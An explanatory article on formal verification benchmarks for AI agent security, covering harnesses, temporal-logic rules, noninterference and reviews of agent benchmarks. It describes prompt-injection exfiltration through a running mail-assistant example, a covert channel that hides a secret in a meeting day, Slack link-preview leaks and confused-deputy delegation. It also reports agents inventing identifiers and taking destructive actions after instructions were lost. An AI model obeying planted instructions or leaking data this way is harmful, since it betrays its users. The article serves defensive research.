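# Formal verification benchmarks for the security of AI agent systems

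## Background: agents, formal verification and benchmarks

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It can query a database, edit a file or send an email, and it chooses each action based on what the previous one returned. Formal verification uses mathematical logic to show that a system, as modelled, cannot break a stated rule. A formal verification benchmark for agent security would be a shared collection of agent designs and security rules, with known answers, on which research groups could run different verification methods and compare the results.

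Demand for such proofs comes largely from the limits of supervision. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance because agents may act in ways people cannot fully monitor and because AI-written code could make verification practical on a larger scale. According to the agenda, verification cannot eliminate all risks but can secure a substantial part of the vulnerable components.

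### The agent and its harness

A language model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program called the *harness*. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes a loop in which this program sends the language model a prompt, carries out the action requested in the reply, feeds back the result and starts again. The harness contains the tool interfaces, the memory, the permission checks and the sandbox, which limits the files, networks and processes that the agent can reach. An *agent* is the language model and the harness together, and a *tool call* is one action that the agent takes through the harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites an example from a coding product's documentation, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the language model inside it.

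The harness matters for security because it turns text into actions. Permission checks and sandboxing, for example, both restrict an agent, but either can fail without the other. An agent inside an intact sandbox can still delete files in its own workspace without authorization, and no approval rule can contain a process that has escaped the sandbox. The harness also affects performance. In one comparison that Gertler and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% on 50 programming tasks in one harness and 12% in another. It therefore means little to call a language model secure without specifying its harness.

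A company's mail assistant might run in a harness with four tools, which let it read an employee's mail, read confidential company files, ask the employee for approval, and send mail outside the company. The employee might ask it to summarize the morning's messages, or to send a supplier a reply that quotes a figure from an internal price list. Whatever the task, the company wants the assistant to follow one rule. Once it has read a confidential file, it must get the employee's approval separately for each mail it sends outside.

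Now suppose a stranger sends the employee a message with a line telling the assistant to open the price list and forward it to the stranger's address. When the employee asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant reads the message, and the language model may follow the stranger's line as if the employee had typed it. *Prompt injection* is text placed in data the agent reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Gertler and colleagues mention a reported case in the code editor Cursor, where a connection to the database service Supabase let text from outside users pass through the same workflow as trusted commands, with the agent's authority over the database.

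Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which a visitor types a database command into a form field. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this remedy does not work for prompt injection. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far and does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Prompt injection may therefore never go away completely.

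A tester can send the mail assistant a thousand hostile messages and count how often it leaks a file, but an attacker can always rephrase the request, and a new version may work. The test results can therefore greatly understate the risk. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had found success rates near zero.

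David C advises relying more on safeguards outside the language model that constrain what the system can do. These safeguards are ordinary software, the kind of system formal verification handles best. A verifier can assume that an attacker has already fooled the language model and check whether the harness still enforces the company's rule, without having to predict which messages would fool the model.

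### Formal model, specification, verifier, verdict

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the standard formal verification procedure, which takes three inputs: a description of the system, a description of its environment, and the property to check. The two descriptions make up the *formal model*, which defines mathematically the states a system can be in and the steps that lead from one to the next. The property is called the *specification* and is written in a formal language so that a program can check it. That program is the *verifier*, and its result is the *verdict*.

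For the mail assistant, a very small formal model is enough to show the parts at work. It tracks three true-or-false facts:

- C: the assistant has read a confidential file during this run.
- A: the harness has an approval on record.
- U: the employee has given an approval that no mail has used yet.

All three start out false, and the tool calls change them.

| Tool call | What happens | Change in the formal model |
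|---|---|---|
| Read mail | The assistant opens a message, possibly from a stranger | None |
| Read file | The assistant opens a confidential file | C becomes true |
| Ask for approval | The employee accepts or declines | On acceptance, A and U become true |
| Send mail outside | The harness lets the mail go only if C is false or A is true | U becomes false |

This description represents the language model only as a source of tool calls, and it allows any call in any order. Seshia and colleagues call a description over-approximate when it may include more behaviour than can really occur. They warn that over-approximation can produce so many false alarms for AI systems that verification becomes useless, and give the example of a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. It is less of a problem for the mail assistant, because the assistant has only four tools and an attacker may well be able to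 steer the language model into an odd sequence of calls.

The company's rule becomes a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events:

□ (send ∧ C → U)

The box means "at every step". The formula requires that an unused approval exists whenever the assistant sends a mail outside after reading a confidential file.

A verifier run on this formal model returns the verdict *violated*, because the harness in the table does not reset A after a mail is sent. The assistant reads the price list, asks for approval, receives it, sends the approved mail, and then sends a second one while A is still true. This list of steps is a *counterexample*, a concrete trace that violates the specification. A *trace* is the recorded sequence of an agent's actions and observations in one run. Adding one line of code that sets A to false whenever a mail leaves changes the verdict to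 *holds*. A verifier can also return *unknown* if it runs out of time or memory before it can determine whether the specification holds. Some tools return a proof or certificate with the verdict *holds*. Such evidence, which a second, independent program can check, is called a *witness*.

Every verdict is relative to the formal model, and what the model omits can still go wrong. The model above ignores the content of mails, so the repaired harness passes even if the employee approves a harmless text and the assistant then sends a different one. Invariant Labs' *Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (2024) gives a subtler example. An agent read a spreadsheet and sent a summary only to its own user, over the chat service Slack. But Slack fetches a preview of every link in a message, so an attacker who had planted instructions in the spreadsheet could make the agent include a link with stolen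 data in the address, and Slack would send that data to the attacker's server when it fetched the preview. The company demonstrated the leak on two widely used agent systems. A proof based on a formal model in which data leaves only through an explicit "send outside" call would have been correct but missed the leak. According to *Trustworthy AI* (2020), the reason to write down the environment is to make explicit the assumptions under which the verdict is valid.

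### Three ways of checking

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) contrasts two approaches to formal verification. In *model checking*, a program determines whether every possible execution of a formal model M satisfies the specification φ, written M ⊨ φ. In *deductive proof*, a logical statement ψ describes the system, and the task is to prove that ψ implies φ, written ⊢ ψ ⇒ φ.

A model checker searches the states of a formal model automatically. Three true-or-false facts allow at most eight states, so it can visit every reachable one in an instant and find the reused approval without any hint from its user. But the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of facts. If the model records, for each mail, whether the employee has approved it and whether it has been sent, each mail has four possible conditions, and ten mails have 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations.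 *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic survey, reports that existing verified systems handle between 5 and 30 actions, while software-engineering tasks may involve hundreds.

Deductive proof avoids the enumeration. The proof for the repaired mail assistant uses an *invariant*, a condition that holds after every step: whenever A is true, U is true. The invariant holds at the start because both are false. Asking for approval makes both true at once, and sending a mail makes both false at once, so no step can break it. If the assistant has read a confidential file and the harness lets a mail go, the permission check guarantees that A is true. U is then true by the invariant, so the specification holds for runs of any length. The argument would have the same form with a thousand mails. But somebody has to find the invariant, and on real code that often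 takes the most work. The routine steps can be left to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. Here it would look for a step that starts with the invariant true and ends with it false, and report that none exists.

*Runtime monitoring* checks each tool call while the agent runs, comparing it with the trace so far and blocking it if it would violate the specification. Invariant Labs built a monitor for rules such as "the agent must not execute code after reading an untrusted e-mail"; it searches the trace for a pair of tool calls that matches the forbidden pattern. A monitor needs no formal model of the language model, so it is easy to attach to an agent whose plans nobody knows in advance. Its verdict is weaker, however, because it covers only one run up to the present action. Dantas and colleagues point out that it cannot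 check actions the agent has not yet generated. A monitor could block the mail assistant's second mail, but it could not reveal the fault in the harness beforehand.

All three can also be wrong. A verifier is *sound* if it never returns "holds" for a property that does not hold. Soundness depends on the verifier's code and mathematics, and other people need some way to test it.

### What "benchmark" means

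The word covers three quite different things in this field, and the titles do little to keep them apart.

Attack suites test agents by attacking them in a simulated workplace and counting the attacks that succeed. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a well-known example, uses mail, banking and travel tasks with hostile instructions planted in the data. A low count is evidence about the attacks in the suite, with the limits that Nasr and colleagues exposed.

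Proof-writing benchmarks test whether an AI can do the work of a verification engineer. In VeriBench, by Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, AI coding agents translate Python programs into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and try to state and prove theorems about them. *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure*, an essay by the security software company Galois, is also about proof-writing benchmarks. These benchmarks don't test whether an agent itself behaves securely, so an AI with a perfect score could still forward a confidential document to a stranger.

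The benchmarks discussed here score methods for verifying agents, whether the method is a model checker, a proof tool or a monitor. A *benchmark item* would consist of a system description, a specification, the stated assumptions and an expected verdict. The mail assistant with the reused approval is a small example, with the expected verdict "violated". Such benchmarks hardly exist yet. Dantas and colleagues found none that jointly measures how many properties a method can specify and check, what resources the checking requires, and how many tasks the agent still completes both correctly and safely.

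The existing literature consists of case studies, in which a group typically picks an agent, writes its own formal model and rules, and reports that its method worked. Each study may be sound, but a reader has little basis for judging which of two methods would serve the mail assistant better, because the systems, rules and units of measurement all differ. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and could only describe the results in words where the units or metrics were incompatible. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences against prompt injection but could not rank them because there was no unified evaluation procedure. With common tasks, two groups could apply their methods to the same faulty harness and the same repaired one, and compare verdicts, running times and human effort.

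Known answers allow an independent check that a case study lacks, since the group that reports a proof has usually also decided what to prove. The benchmark must include correct systems as well as faulty ones, because a verifier that always answered "violated" would catch every fault in a suite made only of faulty harnesses, yet be useless to the company with the mail assistant. Results from a neighbouring field suggest that this danger is real. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that 19 language models wrote to judge whether an agent had completed its task, using hidden cases with known labels. The programs rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of the invalid solutions but accepted only between 21.1% and 70.2% of the valid ones, and many of the false rejections came from programs that rejected everything. The benchmark's main score adds the two percentages and subtracts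 100, so a program that always gives the same answer scores zero.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that benchmarks, by defining success and failure, also define the problem that researchers optimize for. A shared suite of verification tasks could draw attention to rules that companies need, such as the approval rule, or it could reward methods for proving whatever was easiest to write down.

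## What reviews of existing agent benchmarks found

A suite of verification tasks needs security rules precise enough for a program to check. Reviews from 2026 suggest that few published agent benchmarks state such rules, and that very few count the tasks an agent completes both correctly and safely.

### How many benchmarks state a checkable rule

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, by a team at Carnegie Mellon University, covers 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of tool-using agents. The team searched the preprint server arXiv for papers from January 2022 to March 2026, using keywords derived from 15 papers it already knew, and found 553. It excluded papers on robotics and reinforcement learning, where "agent" and "policy" mean something else, which left 413. It then used a language model to screen titles and abstracts, removing 112 papers that did not propose a benchmark.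 On a sample of 100, the model's labels agreed closely with a human reader's (Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The team inspected the remaining 301 papers by hand and dropped 221, most of them because they did not test agents that call tools.

The team looked in each benchmark for a *policy*, meaning the security and safety requirements that the benchmark states, and sorted the policies into four classes. It also separated general-purpose agents from domain-specific agents, which have a fixed range of tasks and only the tools for those tasks.

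| Class of policy | What the benchmark states | General-purpose | Domain-specific | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | Nothing | 38 | 11 | 49 (61%) |
| Goal-setting | A general aim, with the key terms undefined | 14 | 5 | 19 (24%) |
| Verifiable rule | Checkable rules for all of the agent's tasks | 0 | 5 | 5 (6%) |
| Task-specific | Checkable rules for a single task | 1 | 1 | 2 (3%) |
| Unclear | Too little to classify | 2 | 3 | 5 (6%) |

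Only seven benchmarks, or 9%, state requirements that a program could plausibly check. An airline benchmark, for example, includes the rule "If any portion of the flight has already been flown, the agent cannot help." Suppose the agent looks up a booking, the database lists the first leg as flown yesterday, and the agent then calls the cancellation tool. A program can find the cancellation in the trace, compare it with the flight's status and report a violation. Two programmers who wrote this check separately would agree on nearly every trace.

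SafePro, a benchmark of professional tasks, has a goal-setting policy: "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill." The trace contains the request, the tool calls and their results, but it does not record whether the request was unsafe, and the benchmark does not define "unsafe." A second language model could judge whether the request was unsafe, but the verdict would then depend on that model's classification and could not be used to prove anything about the agent.

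Benchmarks that have no policy rely on common sense. AgentHarm expects an agent to refuse when a user asks it to forge a passport, although nobody has told the agent that safety comes before the user's instructions. Benchmarks also differ on what common sense requires. MobileSafetyBench expects an agent always to ask permission before sharing private information, while MPCI-Bench allows the agent to share it if the social context is suitable. A verifier built to MobileSafetyBench's standard would give wrong answers on MPCI-Bench.

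*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks and found that 28 of them use fixed rules for scoring, such as checking whether the agent called the attacker's tool. These rules are usually too narrow to serve as a specification because each covers one planted attack. Such a rule can establish that the mail assistant did not write to a particular stranger, but a specification has to define which mails are allowed in any run.

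The Carnegie Mellon team planned to infer general rules from the scoring of the 20 domain-specific benchmarks that lacked them, but gave up because the tasks often conflicted. In CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark for sales and customer-service software, one task requires the agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether recent discussions qualify a sales lead, while another requires it to answer almost the same question. No single rule fits both labels, so someone would have to decide which label is wrong before either task could become a verification item.

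All five benchmarks with general verifiable rules concern domain-specific agents. The team suggests this is because designers can list the rules in advance when the tasks and tools are limited. This is plausible, but a narrow domain is not enough, since 20 of the 25 domain-specific benchmarks have no such rules. Four of the five are about customer service, so the existing checkable rules come mostly from one kind of job. The count of five seems fairly reliable, since the team followed citations to 61 further candidates and found no more. The percentages are less certain because verifiability is a matter of degree and the team had to choose the cutoffs.

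### Which rules program code can enforce

In its second study, the team examined the few policies with checkable rules to determine which requirements ordinary program code could enforce. It chose the airline policy of τ²-Bench, the most widely used of the four customer-service benchmarks, and the policy of CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant for cars. The team treated each sentence as a candidate requirement, which gave 120 candidates for the airline policy and 18 for CAR-bench.

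The team's third domain came from MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records and had no security policy. The language model GPT-5.2 generated 50 rules from a description of the assistant and its tools. Another 38 came from an automated hazard analysis, a procedure that lists ways a system could cause harm and derives requirements from them. The analysis produced 5,138 candidates, which the team sampled, merged and split with help from language models. The team automated these steps to keep its own preferences out of the policy, but the result may not resemble what a hospital would write.

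The team then set aside sentences that only give information, requirements that no agent behaviour could satisfy, and medical rules that the available tools made impossible.

| Benchmark | Origin of the policy | Requirements left | Enforceable by code | Share of enforceable rules covered by API validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Benchmark designers | 51 | 42 (82%) | 81% |
| CAR-bench | Benchmark designers | 18 | 17 (94%) | 65% |
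| MedAgentBench | Language models | 57 | 34 (60%) | 47% |

A requirement counted as enforceable if at least one of six mechanisms could enforce it. *API validation* checks a tool call before it runs, for example by verifying that the customer who wants to cancel a ticket owns it. A *schema constraint* rejects any output that is neither a well-formed tool call nor a message to the user. With *user confirmation*, the harness rather than the language model asks the customer to confirm. With a *response template*, the harness displays fixed text after an action. *Temporal logic* restricts the order of calls, for example so that no other tool works until the customer has logged in. *Information-flow control* tracks where data comes from and where it goes, and could keep other passengers' details away from the agent.

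The first four mechanisms take little effort to build and are enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements. The other five requirements, all from the generated medical policy, need temporal logic or information-flow control.

Across the three benchmarks, 74% of the requirements are enforceable, but this average depends on how much weight the generated policy gets. In the two policies that benchmark designers wrote, 59 of 69 requirements (86%) are enforceable, and none needs the more elaborate mechanisms that much of the recent research on agent security has developed.

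Even simple mechanisms can leave a lot to verify. The mail assistant's approval rule is one such mechanism, a form of user confirmation, and the harness still broke it by accepting an old approval for a new mail. Somebody has to show that every route to the send tool passes through the check and that the check stores the right facts. A suite could therefore use simple rules and put the difficulty into the harness.

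The requirements that code could not enforce fall into four groups:

- Rules about tone or persona, such as that a medical assistant should remain neutral.
- Rules against invented information, which would require a program to decide whether each statement has support.
- Rules about the order of a conversation, for example that the agent should ask for the customer's details before the trip's.
- Rules that need common sense. The airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and the program would have to recognize what counts as asking.

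Engineers can sometimes replace such a rule with one that code can enforce. The team gives the example of blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can check this easily, but a customer who writes "I want my money back" would not be compensated. A proof that the harness obeys the new rule therefore does not show that the company's original policy is satisfied.

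The team regards its figures as a lower bound because it classified the rules itself, and others might find ways to enforce more of them. Ten of the 34 enforceable medical rules are also incomplete because they depend on expert knowledge that the team did not have, such as the correct dosage units for different drugs. A third study tested whether the guardrails reduce task success when run on working agents.

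### Measuring coverage, overhead and safe completion together

Dantas and colleagues found no benchmark that measures *coverage* (counted as a share of the relevant security rules), *overhead* (the delay that checking adds) and the *safe success rate* (the share of tasks completed both correctly and within the specification) together. They would also like results across different kinds of agents and tasks. The benchmarks they examined address at most two of these four points. Agent-SafetyBench, with 2,000 test cases, measures safety but not verification, and AgentBench measures task success but not safety. τ-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, allows a safe success rate only for customer-service transactions.

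Of the 40 benchmarks Li and colleagues reviewed, 24 measure only safety, so an agent that refused every request would get an excellent score. Another 12 report safety and task success separately, which doesn't show how often an agent achieves both. If an agent completes 60% of its tasks and obeys the rules in 60%, it could do both in anywhere from 20% to 60% of them. Only three benchmarks combine the two in one score, and one more tests for excessive refusal. ST-WebAgentBench, one of the three, attaches written policies to 375 web tasks and counts a task only if the agent finishes it within the policy. On average this score is less than two-thirds of the ordinary completion rate.

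Overhead is even harder to compare. Dantas and colleagues list six systems that restrict agents at runtime, but only AgentSpec comes with a published overhead figure, which is in milliseconds per rule. None of the studies reports how much longer a whole task takes. The survey proposes a three-part score for future benchmarks, but no existing study reports all three parts consistently enough to test the score.

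The survey concluded that no suitable benchmark exists, but its search terms were mostly about verification and only four of the 38 studies it included are benchmarks, which is a narrow base for a claim about benchmarks in general. The survey followed PRISMA, a reporting standard for systematic reviews, and searched six databases in May 2026. One reviewer screened 71 records, read 47 in full and kept 38. In September 2026, three authors repeated the search and screened the results. They agreed well with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81), but the new search returned only 13 of the original 38 studies and found 11 relevant papers that the survey had missed.

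The larger Carnegie Mellon review makes the finding more credible. A benchmark can measure what share of its rules a method can check only if it states some checkable rules, and at most 12 of the 80 benchmarks do, counting all five unclear cases. A suitable benchmark may exist outside the databases or have appeared since, but the survey is unlikely to have overlooked a whole group of them.

### Where verified systems have not been tried

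Dantas and colleagues also compared which kinds of security problem developers had evaluated their systems on, for seven systems that verify or restrict agents. Five systems had a full evaluation on the order of tool calls, and a sixth had a partial one. Credentials and multi-agent systems each had only one partial evaluation. Only LlamaFirewall, a set of guardrails from Meta, had been fully evaluated against adversaries.

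The gap on credentials matters because an agent can follow a rule about the order of calls while using invented credentials. Suppose an airline requires the agent to identify the customer before opening a booking. If the agent submits an invented customer number, the calls still come in the correct order. To catch this, the harness has to compare the number with the airline's records, and the formal model has to distinguish real numbers from invented ones. Agents did invent identifiers in the experiment behind the survey's "verifier tax", in which blocking unsafe actions left few tasks safely completed.

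Testing of multi-agent systems is ahead of verification. Li and colleagues count nine benchmarks for these systems, all of which run in sandboxes with a fixed set of tools. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) rate research on interaction between agents as largely exploratory. In AgentLeak, a benchmark for privacy in multi-agent systems, audits of the final output alone missed 41.7% of the violations because agents also leaked data through messages to one another and through shared memory. This suggests that a formal model would need to include both channels.

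The shortage of adversarial evaluations seems odd at first, because many agent benchmarks are built from attacks. In 13 of the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed, the pressure on the agent comes from its environment, typically from hostile instructions in the data it reads. Two groups of researchers seem to have worked largely separately, with one building attacks without general rules and the other checking rules without an attacker. A verification suite could combine the first group's attacks with the second group's specifications.

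### How certain the published results are

Dantas and colleagues adapted GRADE, a system from medical research, to rate the evidence for the field's main claims. Each claim starts at "high" and drops one level (to "moderate", "low", then "very low") for each of four weaknesses: limitations in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions far from real use, and too little data. "Very low" means that the effect may well be real, but its reported size is likely to differ substantially from what more and larger studies would find.

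Seven of the nine claims received this lowest rating. One concerns translating plain English into a formal planning language, where only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations had the correct meaning. These figures come from a single benchmark in a narrow domain, and the claim's rating was lowered by three levels.

The other two claims are rated "moderate", but neither is about verifying agents. The first is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on Agent-SafetyBench, and the second is that language models write grammatically valid temporal-logic formulas more than 90% of the time. In the September check, all three raters judged three of the studies behind the second claim to be outside the survey's scope because they involved no agent. No claim about checking or restraining an agent is therefore rated above "very low". The scale is also lenient, because GRADE normally starts observational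 studies at "low". According to the survey, certainty would improve if several laboratories ran the same tasks, published their code and reported confidence intervals, much of which a shared benchmark would make possible.

### Published benchmarks and deployed agents

All of these reviews describe what researchers wrote into benchmarks. The Carnegie Mellon team uses benchmark policies as a stand-in for the requirements of real deployments and warns that these policies may reflect the interests of the benchmark builders. An airline may have a complete rulebook that no benchmark reproduces. The 74% figure for enforceable requirements is likewise a poor forecast for a company's mail assistant, whose rules might mostly cover approvals and confidential files.

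A company also cannot assume that safety rankings from one benchmark will match those from others. Li and colleagues ran 12 language models on four benchmarks and compared the safety rankings. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and unrelated rankings would agree at least that well about 94% of the time. Some disagreement is expected because the four benchmarks cover three different risks, but this means that a good result on one risk is weak evidence about another.

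Li and colleagues also describe a failure that requires no attacker and that none of the 40 benchmarks tests for. When a conversation becomes too long for the language model to take in, the harness replaces it with a summary, which may omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting". They cite real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions. The mail assistant's approval rule could be lost in the same way if it appeared only in the prompt. A permission check in the harness would still work, provided that the harness keeps its record of opened files and unused approvals outside the conversation.

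## Theory: which security properties can be defined and what a proof of them means

A program can check the mail assistant's approval rule by reading one trace, because the rule concerns the order of events in a single run. Other security requirements, such as keeping confidential figures secret, depend on how different runs compare. This difference determines which tools can check a rule and what a verdict of "holds" means.

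### Rules about a single run

A *trace property* is the set of traces that a rule allows. A system satisfies the property if every trace it can produce belongs to the set, so a single forbidden trace is enough to show that the system violates it.

Temporal logic describes such sets with formulas. Textbook versions usually assume that a run never ends, but an agent's run ends when it finishes the task or the user closes the session. Finite-trace temporal logic evaluates a formula at step i of a trace whose steps run from 0 to n:

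| Symbol | Reading | True at step i if |
|---|---|---|
| □φ | always | φ is true at every step from i to n |
| ◇φ | eventually | φ is true at some step from i to n |
| ○φ | next | i < n and φ is true at step i + 1 |
| ◆φ | once | φ is true at some step from 0 to i |
| ●φ | previously | i > 0 and φ is true at step i − 1 |
| φ S ψ | since | ψ is true at some step k ≤ i, and φ is true at every step after k up to i |

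A *safety* property forbids something bad, and nothing that happens later can undo a violation. A *liveness* property requires something good to happen eventually. For example, the formula □(ask → ◇answer) requires the employee to answer every request for approval. If the employee closes the laptop before answering, the formula is false on that finite trace. A tool that treats the run as interrupted rather than finished would return a different verdict, so a benchmark item with a liveness property has to define when a run ends.

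The approval rule is a safety property. The earlier formula for it relied on U, a fact that the formal model stores, but the events in the trace are enough. Let *read* mean that the assistant opens a confidential file, *ok* that the employee accepts a request, and *send* that a mail leaves the company:

□(send ∧ ◆read → ●(¬send S ok))

Whenever an email is sent after a confidential file has been opened, the employee must have accepted a request earlier, and no other email may have been sent between that acceptance and this email. The rule should not rely on the harness's own record of approvals, as in □(send ∧ C → A), because the faulty harness satisfies that formula even when it reuses an old approval.

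Writing the formula also exposes a gap in the English rule. Suppose the employee approves a mail, the assistant then opens the price list, and the mail goes out. The formula allows this, even though the employee gave approval before the assistant had opened any confidential file. Replacing *ok* with (ok ∧ ◆read) counts only approvals given after such a file was read. The company has to decide which version it wants, because the same harness can satisfy the original formula and violate the stricter one.

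### Least privilege and delegation

Under *least privilege*, a program holds only the permissions its task requires. Let N(task) be the set of tool calls that a task needs. A summary of the inbox needs only the tool that reads mail, while a reply that quotes the price list needs all four tools. For every tool call c, the rule is

□(call(c) → c ∈ N(task))

If the task were a summary, the stranger's instruction would fail as soon as the assistant tried to open the price list. But someone has to choose N(task) before the assistant reads any mail. If the language model chose it halfway through the run, the stranger's text could influence the choice.

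The formula checks whether the assistant stays within its set of permissions during a run, but it cannot check whether the set is as small as possible, because that depends on whether any other run could complete the task without one of those permissions.

Delegation raises a similar question when the mail assistant passes the summarizing to a second agent. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, propose security principles for the protocols through which agents call tools and each other. One principle is that the permissions agent A passes to agent B must be a subset of A's own:

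delegation[A][B] ⊆ original_caps[A]

They also say in words that passing permissions further down a chain must not widen them. Taken literally, the formula is stricter. The summarizer got its permission to read mail from the mail assistant, so that permission is not one of the summarizer's original ones. If the summarizer passed it to a translation agent, it would violate the formula, even though no agent would gain a power that the mail assistant lacked. Two groups could therefore both claim to check that delegation never widens authority and reach opposite verdicts on the same system, because one used the formula and the other used the verbal description.

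Neither version stops an attack described by Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*. An agent without access to a sensitive tool gives an innocent-sounding task to an agent that has access, which then uses its own permission. The summarizer could do this by adding a request for the price list to its summary. No permission changes hands, so a rule about passing permissions has nothing to catch. A stricter rule would allow a call only if everyone on whose behalf it happens holds the permission:

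□(call(b, c) on behalf of a → c ∈ caps(a) ∩ caps(b))

The difficulty is deciding on whose behalf a language model acts, since anything it has read may have influenced the call.

### Noninterference: why one trace is not enough

Suppose the price list contains a figure that is either 40 or 60. A stranger's message tells the assistant to propose a meeting on Friday if the figure is above 50 and on Thursday otherwise. Two runs differ only in the figure:

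| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret figure | 40 | 60 |
| Messages and requests | The same | The same |
| Tool calls | Read mail, read file, ask, send | Read mail, read file, ask, send |
| Employee's answer | Accepts | Accepts |
| Mail to the stranger | "Can we meet on Thursday?" | "Can we meet on Friday?" |

Both runs satisfy the approval rule, and neither mail would look suspicious to the employee. But the stranger can tell from the day whether the figure is above 50.

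*Noninterference* is the property that changing secret inputs never changes what an outsider can observe. Let in(t) be all the non-secret inputs in trace t, and out(t) everything the outsider sees. For a system without randomness, the definition is

for all traces t and t′: in(t) = in(t′) → out(t) = out(t′)

No trace property can express this. An assistant that always proposes Thursday leaks nothing, and the same is true of one that always proposes Friday. A trace property that accepts both assistants must allow the trace with 40 and Thursday as well as the trace with 60 and Friday. Those are the only two traces of the leaking assistant, so the property would accept that assistant too.

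Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, explains that requirements about information flow need an analysis of how several executions relate. Clarkson and Schneider introduced the name *hyperproperties* for such requirements in 2008. A hyperproperty is a property of a whole set of traces. Ordinary temporal logic refers to one trace at a time, so Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, presented HyperLTL, a logic that can name several traces in one formula:

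∀π ∀π′ (□(in_π = in_π′) → □(out_π = out_π′))

Existing tools can check some hyperproperties through *self-composition*, in which the verifier runs two copies of the system with equal public inputs and possibly different secrets. The requirement that their outputs match is then an ordinary property of a single run of the pair. Schneider's *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* describes how this lets engineers verify security conditions with tools they already use on industrial designs. The verifier has more states to search, since a model with eight states becomes a pair with up to 64.

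A benchmark that scores agents by checking one trace at a time cannot detect leaks that violate noninterference, because showing such a violation requires comparing two traces. A benchmark item on noninterference therefore needs a counterexample format that holds two traces.

### Approved release

One of the mail assistant's jobs is to quote the price list in replies. Strict noninterference would forbid this, because such a reply depends on the list. Allowing it requires *declassification*, the deliberate release of secret information. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime system for agents, cites earlier work that classifies release rules by what a program releases, who may release it, where and when. For the mail assistant, a rule could let the employee release one figure through the send tool, once per approval.

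The definition then requires equal outputs only from runs that also agree on the released information:

in(t) = in(t′) ∧ released(t) = released(t′) → out(t) = out(t′)

Whether an assistant passes can depend on how the property defines released information. If the full text of the approved mail counts as released, the assistant that encodes the figure in a weekday passes, because the employee approved the word "Friday". If only the figures that the employee has marked for release count, the assistant fails. The first definition is easier to enforce but relies on the employee to notice the code.

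*APPA* (2026), a system for controlling information flow in agents, ties each release to a single call. Its rule no_prior(k) permanently forbids a call once event k has happened, unless a registered authority grants a waiver for that call alone. If k is the opening of a confidential file, this closely matches the company's approval rule and excludes the reused approval. The theorem about these waivers covers only calls that need one, so it does not apply to a harmful call that the ordinary policy permits.

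### Randomness

A language model usually picks its words at random from a probability distribution, and the same request can produce different mails. The definition with equal outputs would therefore fail even if the assistant never opened the price list. *Probabilistic noninterference* compares probabilities instead. For any two secrets s and s′ and any set O of possible observations, it requires

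|Pr[O | s] − Pr[O | s′]| ≤ δ

where δ is the largest difference that the definition tolerates. Suppose the assistant proposes Friday with probability 0.5 if the figure is 40 and 0.6 if it is 60, so δ is 0.1. If both figures are equally likely beforehand, a stranger who sees one mail can guess the figure correctly 55% of the time. After 100 independent mails, the stranger can guess correctly about 84% of the time by counting Fridays. An item therefore has to fix both δ and the number of mails that the outsider can observe.

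*PACE* (2026), a system that controls agents' tool calls, uses probabilistic noninterference as a standard for comparison but does not claim to achieve it. One obstacle is that a tool description can affect an agent differently in every context, and no audit of the description can list all the contexts.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) develops a guarantee for a small programming language in which values carry security labels. Only inputs with the same label or a lower one can influence a result, so a reply shaped by the price list must carry the price list's label or a higher one. The harness can check this label before it sends the reply, without knowing how the language model wrote it. The guarantee is *termination-insensitive*, which means it doesn't cover what an outsider learns from whether a run finishes. For example, if the harness stopped the assistant only when the figure was above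 50, a missing reply would reveal that the figure was above 50, just as the word "Friday" would.

### Attempts at a common catalogue

A shared suite would benefit from a standard list of properties, and researchers have tried to write one in several styles. Allegrini and colleagues specified 30 properties in temporal logic for systems with several agents. Sixteen concern the *host agent*, the program that receives the user's request, splits it into sub-tasks, passes them to tools or other agents, and assembles the answer. The other 14 concern how a sub-task moves between states such as "created", "in progress", "failed" and "completed".

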